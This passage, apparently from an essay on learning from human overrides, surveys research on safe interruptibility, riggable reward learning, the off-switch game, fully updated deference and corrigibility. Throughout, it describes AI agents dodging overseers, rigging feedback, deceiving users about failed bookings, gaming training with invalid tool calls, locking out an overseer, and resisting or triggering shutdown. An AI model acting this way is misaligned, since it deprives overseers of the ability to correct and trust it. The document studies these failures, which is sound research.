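Their own method, RIFT, has the agent stay close to the policy $\pi_0$ that it started with. It maximises

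$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one and $\omega$ sets the price of moving. The lander then landed, since its original policy already contained some idea of landing. RIFT also did better than RLIF when interventions were rare or uninformative. But the penalty for being stopped is still there. Take a one-step version in which the storage agent starts out choosing between the drives at random and faces a 75% chance of an override on the legal drive. With $\omega = 0.5$, it ends up choosing the legal drive 18% of the time instead of 50%. Staying close to old habits is a good defence against a lander that never lands, and a weaker one against an agent that already spends half its time unwatched.

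Some methods extend the penalty to earlier steps. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robots in dexterous tasks, penalises several steps before a takeover, the latest most heavily. This helps when the mistake happened a little earlier, but it also penalises harmless steps that lead to situations where people tend to intervene. The method keeps the penalty from outweighing the reward for completing the task, and counts only a limited number of takeovers in each run. A task reward would discourage a lander from staying in the air, but it would not keep the storage agent on the legal drive, because the agent also gets reward on the photo drive.

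In principle, a penalty could meet the condition if it were large enough to make up for the times when nobody is looking. If the overseer catches a harmful deletion with probability $q$, a penalty of $1/q$ gives an expected penalty of $q \times 1/q = 1$, whatever $q$ is. The penalty would be 1.33 on the legal drive, and 10 on a drive where one deletion in ten is checked at random. No penalty works where nobody ever checks, which is a good argument for the randomised inspections that Leike and colleagues suggest. The company also has to know $q$, and the agent must not be able to change it. If the agent can halve its chance of being caught by deleting in large batches, it also halves its expected penalty.

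### What this means for language-model agents

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which none of the proofs above cover. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. If an attempt loses its reward because it was stopped, training makes every step in it less likely, including the harmless one that took the agent to the watched drive. This seems closer to empirical Sarsa than to Q-learning.

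Small tests provide thin evidence for the same conclusion. A2C, which pressed the button in the off-switch test, is a policy-gradient method, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, on a task with three options worth 1, 0 and −1, in which the options the agent favoured least were the most likely to take effect. The three rules above always chose the best option and earned −0.46 on average. REINFORCE chose the best and middle options about equally often and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the changes to its actions nor benefited from taking them into account. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation of its behaviour to later work.

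Studies of interrupted language models have mostly tested how well the models handle interruptions. Zou and colleagues found that web-browsing agents often kept using outdated assumptions after a user changed the request. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that interrupted models sometimes gave wrong answers very confidently. Neither study trained a model on interruptions, so they don't show whether a model would learn to avoid them.

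Experiments on cheating are more relevant, since a penalty for detected cheating works much like a penalty for a takeover. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), applying a fixed penalty whenever the system caught a model cheating during training also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, stronger penalties cut the rate from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), however, weak penalties failed to stop models from cheating, and some models learned to evade the monitor.

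The fall in cheating on new tasks suggests that the model learned something about cheating in general, not only about the situations where it had been caught. But a model that had learned to expect detection everywhere would have produced the same results. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to signal to the model when nobody was checking, as Leike and colleagues did in their absent supervisor environment.

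The difference can be much easier to see in agents that learn from written notes. After the overseer has stopped a storage agent a few times, the agent might write in its memory file "don't delete contracts less than ten years old", or it might write "deletions on the legal drive usually get stopped". Both notes are true, and either could lower the override rate. An engineer who reads the file can keep the first note and delete the second, although the agent may be able to work out the second again from its logs.

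## When an agent can influence the lesson it is taught

The agents in the last section pursued a fixed reward function, or one that engineers had corrected. A company may instead want overrides to keep updating the reward function automatically while the agent works. The agent's actions then affect its reward in two ways. They change what happens to the folders, and they change which overrides occur, which changes what the agent is rewarded for afterwards.

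Suppose the storage company has two overseers. The day overseer comes from the legal department and stops most deletions of old contracts. The night overseer is responsible for disk space and stops hardly any. If the agent sets its own schedule and handles contracts at night, the company's software will learn to treat deleting them as acceptable. An agent with a fixed reward function could avoid being stopped by moving to an unwatched drive, but this agent's schedule also changes which deletions the software learns to count as good.

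*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this feedback tampering. Designers expect the reward function to end up right as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent not avoiding the person who corrects the function. The agent tampers if it makes one of those conditions fail. In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. People want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent walks past a user, who corrects it. An agent that aims to keep being rewarded for rocks therefore has a reason to walk around the user.

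### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out the mathematics. Let $h_n$ be a complete history of $n$ actions and observations, $\pi$ the agent's policy, and $\xi$ its initial beliefs about which environment $\mu$ it is in. A learning process $\rho$ is any rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability once the history is complete. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

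$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid \pi,\xi)\sum_{R} P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n)$$

The history appears in this formula both as the thing to be scored and as the evidence that decides which reward function does the scoring. The average reward function that a history teaches is

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the expected lesson

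$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the lesson in a direction it prefers.

Suppose the storage agent can earn 10 points a week under the "clear" reward function but only 1 under "keep", because there is less to delete. It asks an overseer whether it may delete a test batch of contracts. If the overseer allows the deletion, the agent adopts "clear"; otherwise it adopts "keep". The night overseer allows such deletions 90% of the time and the day overseer 20%. The agent expects $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1$ points if it asks at night and $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.8$ if it asks by day, so it asks at night. The process is riggable because the agent can choose when to ask and so change which reward function it is likely to adopt.

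A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, through some rule $\eta$, and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in:

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The storage company's process would meet this definition if both overseers applied the same written retention rule without mistakes, because either would reveal the same rule.

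Armstrong and colleagues illustrate all three terms with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1.

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The child discovers something that was already settled.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable. In a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the career, so no fact about the family does.
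- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child is choosing a career by choosing whom to ask.

### Needless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example in a small grid world. A robot starts with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the robot's reward by 0.1. A robot that asks nobody gives the two careers equal weight.

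They compared a standard agent, which learns its goal from whichever parent it asks first, with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own goal | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
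| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case the agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only once she has given it, so the agent spends four extra moves asking her. A storage agent might likewise send the night overseer a batch of contracts just to get it approved. The review takes up the overseer's time, and the company learns nothing from it.

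The second agent knows that either parent would send it to the stethoscope. As long as it doesn't ask, it can count the money at half value, which gives $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. A storage agent in the same position is unsure whether contracts matter and expects any override to teach it that they should be kept. It leaves contracts out of the batches that overseers open and continues deleting them elsewhere. The override rate falls because the company no longer gets the overrides it most needs.

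The third agent asks the father because he is closer, not to get a particular answer, and he disagrees with the mother half the time. A storage agent that sends its questions to whichever overseer replies fastest would do the same kind of damage if only the legal department's answer should count.

All these agents learned by Q-learning, which offers no protection here because people's answers change the reward itself.

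Rigging can even make an agent do something that is worse by every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses an extra point for asking the mother, and knows she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child still asks her, because that yields $10 - 1 = 9$ points, while asking the father yields 1. Yet under either career, the child would have scored one point more by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this, and that every riggable process leads to it under some reassignment of the reward functions.

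### Why unriggable is not enough

An agent can reverse the goals it learns from an unriggable process. In another example by Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance that its goal will be "White wins" is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it can then earn the point by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

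Similarly, suppose an overseer flags one of two storage drives each morning for an agent to clear. The overseer always picks the drive with the more awkward folders, and over time flags each drive equally often. If the agent swaps the drives' names on the overseer's screen each morning, each drive still has a 50% chance of being flagged, but the agent always clears the easier drive, which the overseer wanted to keep.

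An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process $\rho$ with beliefs $\xi$, there is an uninfluenceable process $\rho'$, with beliefs $\xi'$ over a possibly larger set of environments, under which the agent expects the same observations whatever it has seen and done so far. Every complete history also teaches the same average reward function:

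$$e_{\rho'}(h_n) = e_\rho(h_n)$$

The agent therefore behaves in the same way under both processes.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem also covers the chess player who loses on purpose. The example of the two independent parents shows the problem. If $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, the correct goal in the matching uninfluenceable process is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ in a family where both parents would say "banker", and $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ where they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know what the father would say, and the average of the two goals is exactly $R_B$. But the first goal penalizes success as a doctor, which neither parent intended. The lesson now depends on facts the agent can't control, but these need not be the facts people care about.

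### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a goal written in an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago can't affect that goal, but an agent told to pursue the goal that will be there in an hour can write one itself. The remedy is to tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

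Formally, the designers choose a fixed default policy $\pi_0$ and define the correct reward function by what people would have taught an agent that followed it:

$$P(R\mid \eta_{\pi_0},\mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n\mid \pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

In the grid world, the default policy was to walk to the mother. The storage company might choose as its default policy a simple program that shows every planned deletion to the legal department and waits. Its agent would then pursue the reward function that the department's responses to that program would have produced, so the agent would gain nothing by moving contracts to the night shift.

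Somebody still has to choose the default policy, and the outcome depends heavily on that choice. The mother's word was final only because the designers had the default agent walk to her. The agent must also predict what people would have done in a situation that never happened. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if people's responses arise in the same way in the real and hypothetical situations, but they warn that the prediction can require a lot of computation. The agent also still has a reason to find out what people would have said, and it might do so by unwelcome means, such as interrogating them.

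The most serious drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose it invents a way of merging folders that scrambles their dates, and the overseer stops it. The default program would never have merged anything, so nobody would have made that correction in the imagined world, and the agent may treat it as irrelevant. The company most needs overrides for a capable agent's new kinds of mistakes, which a simple default policy is least likely to make.

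There may also be no settled fact about what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose reward function $R_\theta$ depends on a changeable state $\theta$ that the AI system can affect. The same deletion can then score well under an overseer's present values and badly under last year's. The counterfactual remedy uses the values the overseer would have had if they had never worked with the agent. This rules out manipulation, but it also discards whatever the real overseer has sensibly learned from experience.

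### Whether overrides must be riggable

Armstrong and colleagues end by claiming, without proof, that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". Overrides happen while the agent runs, so the claim seems to apply to all learning from them.

However, an override doesn't have to modify the learning process. It can be evidence that a fixed rule interprets. In the off-switch example based on Jeon and colleagues' formula, a learner gave "keep" a 20% chance, which rose to 65% if the overseer stopped a deletion and fell to 3% if not. If the overseer behaves as the formula assumes, the learner should expect a stop 27% of the time, and

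$$0.27 \times 0.65 + 0.73 \times 0.03 \approx 0.20$$

When a learner interprets evidence with a correct model, the evidence doesn't change the learner's belief on average. So the agent can't expect to shift that belief in either direction by showing the overseer a deletion.

Suppose the overseer has fallen asleep and the learner doesn't have that information. Nobody stops the deletion, and the probability of "keep" falls to 3% every time. An agent that can choose when to act can rig the lesson by acting while the overseer is asleep, although the formula hasn't changed. If the learner had that information, it would ignore the silence and the probability would stay at 20%.

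Learning from overrides can therefore be unriggable in principle, but only if the learner's model is right about every overseer in every condition the agent can bring about. That includes an overseer who has 300 requests to get through on a Friday afternoon or has just read a very persuasive summary. No company has such a model. Overseers will also want to change the learning software when they notice it misinterpreting them, which modifies the process at run time, and what they notice depends partly on what the agent shows them. So the remark is probably right about real systems, though some will be far easier to rig than others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

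The agent's choice of overseer isn't always harmful. In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), an agent that could choose which teacher to ask earned more reward than one whose teachers were picked at random, because it could ask more informative questions. That agent had a model of how its teachers differed. A storage agent makes good use of the same freedom when it sends contracts to the legal department because that department knows the most about them.

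*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) found that even an assistant that is trying to help can have a reason to interfere with what a person sees. If the person picks whatever looks best at the moment, interfering can help the assistant learn what they prefer. This reason disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences. This supports giving overseers a way to state their preferences in writing as well as a stop button.

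Another remedy is to have people judge a separate action from the one the agent takes. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes this so that an action that distorts people's feedback doesn't gain approval by doing so. The proof assumes that approval is otherwise accurate and that the distortion is the same whatever action people are asked about. The paper acknowledges that the second assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise approval for themselves in particular. Overrides don't fit this scheme, since people override what the agent is actually doing. But the company could also ask the overseer about hypothetical actions, such as deleting a contract, while the agent is doing something else, such as clearing photos.

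### Learning between deployments

The storage company could leave the agent unchanged for a month, then study the overrides and release a new version. An agent that optimises only this month's reward gains nothing by influencing next month's reward function. Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that learn while in use. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to agents that learn in separate phases, but they do not work out the details.

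Freezing the agent removes a motive to influence what it is taught, but the training data still come from its behaviour. If it happened to delete contracts mostly at night, the next version will learn from a night overseer who did not intervene.

The way a company picks new versions can also bring the motive back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing the data they will meet later. It calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and says that a change in the training regime can reveal it. One such change is population-based training, which runs several copies of a learner and replaces the weaker ones with variants of the stronger. Suppose the storage company runs four versions of its agent and each month copies the one with the fewest overrides. A version that happens to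 work on contracts at night will spread, although none of the versions planned beyond the end of the month.

*MONA* (2025) goes further and trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action. People supply the foresight by approving actions they expect to turn out well. This removes the incentive to set up a later reward, such as by getting contracts onto the night shift now so that deleting them is rewarded next week. The method doesn't help if a single action can mislead the person who approves it.

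*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that relying on people to decide when and how an agent is updated lowers its performance indefinitely. The argument applies to agents that receive a trustworthy reward after deployment. When the reward comes from overrides, waiting to update the agent also gives people time to check whether the month's lesson is right.

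### Language models that learn from their users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that language models can learn to influence the people who rate them. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They retrained it after each round of conversations, so it learned between deployments.

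In one setting, the model's tool failed when it tried to book a ticket, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The encouragement took only a single reply, so an agent that looks only one step ahead could also learn this behaviour.

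The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did little to help users with harmful habits, even when it made up up to three quarters of the training data. When a second model filtered out bad conversations, the first stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

The experiment used simulated users, so it can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues also note that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. An overseer is more like a user in this respect, because a storage agent, for example, may work with the same two people for a year and have a log of what each of them allows.

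The evidence about paid raters is weaker. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training models on people's comparisons between answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that it can make models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then found major bugs in the study's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for its claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines the related habit of telling people what they want to hear. It describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and says that evidence doesn't cleanly separate the causes.

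Companies have since reported results from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes models that Meta trained partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. In a live test, the version trained more strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. But helpfulness and safety scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and models trained too hard began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used hearts to close a conversation, so the models had presumably learned to prompt hearts by saying goodbye.

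OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious case. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started. The company thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, but it had made several other changes at the same time. OpenAI had released the update after its automated tests and a trial with users looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

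The closest parallel to the storage agent is Composer, a coding agent made by Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to avoid bad feedback. The training software threw away any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent began making invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It edited less and less until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. This is much like the robot that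 never asked its parents, except that Composer avoided the lesson by asking questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, so each trick serves as a bug report. That seems right for broken tool calls, which annoy people immediately. The argument is less convincing when the agent has talked a user out of a booking, or when the overseer never saw the contracts.

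A model can distort what it is taught without seeking good feedback. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They then trained it on rankings from a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which judged the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%, although GPT-4.1 preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. When human raters compared pairs of answers, only the winning answer contained the word in 36% of comparisons, and only the losing answer did in 1%. Generating several answers and keeping the one that scored best also made the word more common, but to a lesser degree. That method also amplified sexism, brand promotion and talk of self-preservation.

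Three reward models designed to resist such errors either let the habit spread or slowed it at the cost of much smaller gains in quality. Hahm and colleagues had deliberately trained the link between quality and bias into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. (A model might also do this on purpose: Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models can affect the outcome of their training through what they try during it.)

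Overrides can have the same flaw. Suppose the storage agent happens to write careful plans for deleting contracts and sloppy ones for archiving them. Overseers who stop the sloppy plans will teach it to delete contracts, unless they record that they objected to how the plans were written, not to archiving.

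## Whether an agent that has learned from overrides still has reason to accept them

Suppose the storage company has avoided all the problems described so far. Its agent works where people can stop it, doesn't steer what it learns, and has learned a good deal about which folders people need. The overseer now tries to stop another deletion, but the agent could evade the stop, for example by finishing before it takes effect. An agent that predicts its overseer well may gain little by waiting for the overseer's decision.

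### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the best-known argument that an agent can have a reason to wait. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can announce the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off. Or the robot can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The argument has four premises:

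- The robot's only aim is to get the person what they want.
- The robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative.
- The person knows more about $U$ than the robot does, and tends to allow good actions and stop bad ones.
- The person's decision is the robot's only further source of information about $U$.

If the person always judges rightly, a robot that waits gets $U$ when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it never does worse by waiting. Its gain over the better of its other two options is

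$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

The first term is the robot's gain over switching itself off, and the second is its gain over acting at once. Both are positive as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

Suppose deleting a certain kind of folder is worth 10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. At $p = 0.6$, acting at once is worth $6 - 4 = 2$. With a perfect overseer, deferring is worth 6, so the agent gains 4 by waiting. A more realistic overseer judges rightly 95% of the time, which gives

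$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{acting:}\quad & 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10\\
\text{deferring:}\quad & 0.95 \times 10p - 0.05 \times 10(1-p) = 10p - 0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

| Chance that the deletion is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

An agent of this kind has a reason to wait for the overseer's answer only if the answer could change its mind, which here requires $p$ to be below 0.95, the overseer's own accuracy. At $p = 0.6$, a stop would lower the agent's estimate to about 0.07, so the agent would agree that the deletion was a bad idea. At $p = 0.99$, a stop would lower it only to 0.84, and the agent would conclude that the overseer had probably made a mistake.

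Higher stakes give the agent more reason to defer. If the penalty for a wrong deletion is 100 instead of 10, the agent does better by deferring until $p$ reaches about 0.995.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off when the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch.

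### How learning can remove the reason to wait

When the overseer allows a deletion, the agent becomes more confident about the next one like it. If all folders of this kind are alike and the overseer's mistakes are independent, each allowed deletion multiplies the odds that such deletions are good by 0.95/0.05, or 19. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.6 reaches 0.966 after one allowed deletion and 0.998 after two. By then it has learned enough from the overseer that it no longer has reason to accept the overseer's stops. Real folders differ, so a real agent's confidence should still rise, but more slowly.

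Designers could keep the agent artificially unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. It produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a 2025 version of the model, the person tells the robot what they prefer. The paper proves that if the person makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty is not always enough.

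The confident agent may not be doing anything wrong. In 1,000 deletions at $p = 0.99$, an agent that acts alone does harm about 10 times. An overseer who is right 95% of the time would prevent nine or ten of the harmful deletions but would also block about 50 good ones. If blocking a good deletion is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the company is better off without the stops.

That holds only if 0.99 is the true figure. If the agent is overconfident and only 80% of these deletions are good, acting is worth 6 and deferring is worth 7.5. The agent still calculates with 0.99, so it bypasses the overseer exactly when the overseer is most useful.

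### Fully updated deference

The fourth premise fails for most real agents because they can learn about people in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that such a robot might disable its off switch, gather information about people, and decide for itself.

Suppose the storage agent is at $p = 0.6$, where deferring is worth 5.5. It could instead lock the overseer out, read the company's email and retention policies, and work out with 99% accuracy whether the deletion is good. That is worth 5.9, or 5.7 if we subtract 0.2 for the research. The agent therefore has a reason to bypass the overseer even while it is quite uncertain about the deletion.

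Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports his exchange about it with Stuart Russell, who worked on the off-switch game. The article's example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. When people try to shut it down, it asks them for the colour and carries on.

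Yudkowsky argues that an agent stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. It can foresee that moment, so it has a reason to protect itself now. If its rule for learning what people want is faulty, the evidence it gathers leads it to the wrong goal, and letting people shut it down is never its best option.

Russell replies that investigating is an action whose value to people the agent doesn't know, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the agent should announce its plan and let people decide. In the example, if the agent sees a 5% chance that locking out the overseer does extra damage worth 10, the plan is worth 5.2, and deferring is better again. Russell adds that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if it had started by giving the right one zero probability. If the goal it ended up with were 0.1% off, people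 would still get at least 99.9% of what the right goal would have given them, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.

Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people can now state would lead an agent to something far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce an agent that nobody needed to stop, but if people made a mistake in writing the rule, they couldn't stop the resulting agent.

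According to the article, the disagreement is about whether the agent can end up with a wrong model that no evidence will correct. That seems right, and for overrides it favours Yudkowsky, because models commonly leave out the truth. If the storage agent's model describes folders only by size, age and date of last use, it assigns zero probability to the rule "keep whatever the legal department owns", and no number of stops will teach the agent that rule. People keep the power to override partly because they may have made mistakes like this one, including in the software that learns from overrides.

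### When disobedience serves people better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when such a robot learns from the person's orders over time. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does what it thinks the person would really prefer. An order of this kind resembles an override that replaces one action with another. They measured two things:

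$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{obedience} &= P(\text{the robot does what the person ordered})\\
\text{autonomy advantage} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $R$ is the value of an action to the person. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model, which makes the best use of all the orders so far, never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns, its obedience falls, until it follows only the orders that really are best. The more erratic the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it takes longer to learn.

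These results assume that the robot's model includes every feature people care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of these features from the model in simulation, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

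They also proposed a test the robot can run on its own model. The robot obeys the first few orders whatever it thinks of them, and checks whether each one would be the best choice under any preferences its model allows. Suppose the storage agent's model includes only size and age, and the overseer tells it to delete the one folder of three that is exactly halfway between the other two on both measures. If each feature adds to or subtracts from a folder's score, no weighting of size and age puts the middle folder first. If the robot often gets orders that its model can't explain, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying.

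In simulations where the test used ten orders, this robot outperformed an unchecked one when features were missing and matched it when none were. Ten orders may not be enough for the storage agent. If the overseer's decision depends on a legal rule in only one folder in 500, the test will most likely detect no problem. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

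### Making acceptance independent of confidence

In all these models, the agent accepts correction only because it estimates that doing so will lead to a better outcome. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent whose acceptance doesn't depend on that estimate. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps people's attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any new agents it builds do the same. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as an appealing, "universally neutral" target because it doesn't require designers to specify everything people value.

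Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty as a solution. Their example is an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent scores outcomes by $U_N$, its normal goal, if nobody presses the button, and by $U_S$, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. It is hard to decide how much shutdown should be worth. If the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, it will give up as much as 0.6 points to make a press 10 percentage points less likely. If shutting down is worth 15, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by deleting something important in front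 of the overseer.

A method called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed, removes both incentives. It adds a compensation to $U_S$ that depends on the agent's earlier action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. It shuts down when somebody presses the button, but until then it chooses as if nobody ever will, much like a safely interruptible agent.

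Soares and colleagues proved that this goes wrong in two ways. First, the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the storage agent writes a program to do its deleting, and making that program obey the stop button would lower the agent's score by a hundredth of a point. The agent won't do it, however much damage an unstoppable program could do, because the compensation would make up for that loss too if the button were pressed.

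Second, the agent can raise its expected score by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it counts only the cases in which the button is not pressed, and those are all heads. Similarly, a storage agent might set up an alarm that gets it stopped whenever a job goes badly.

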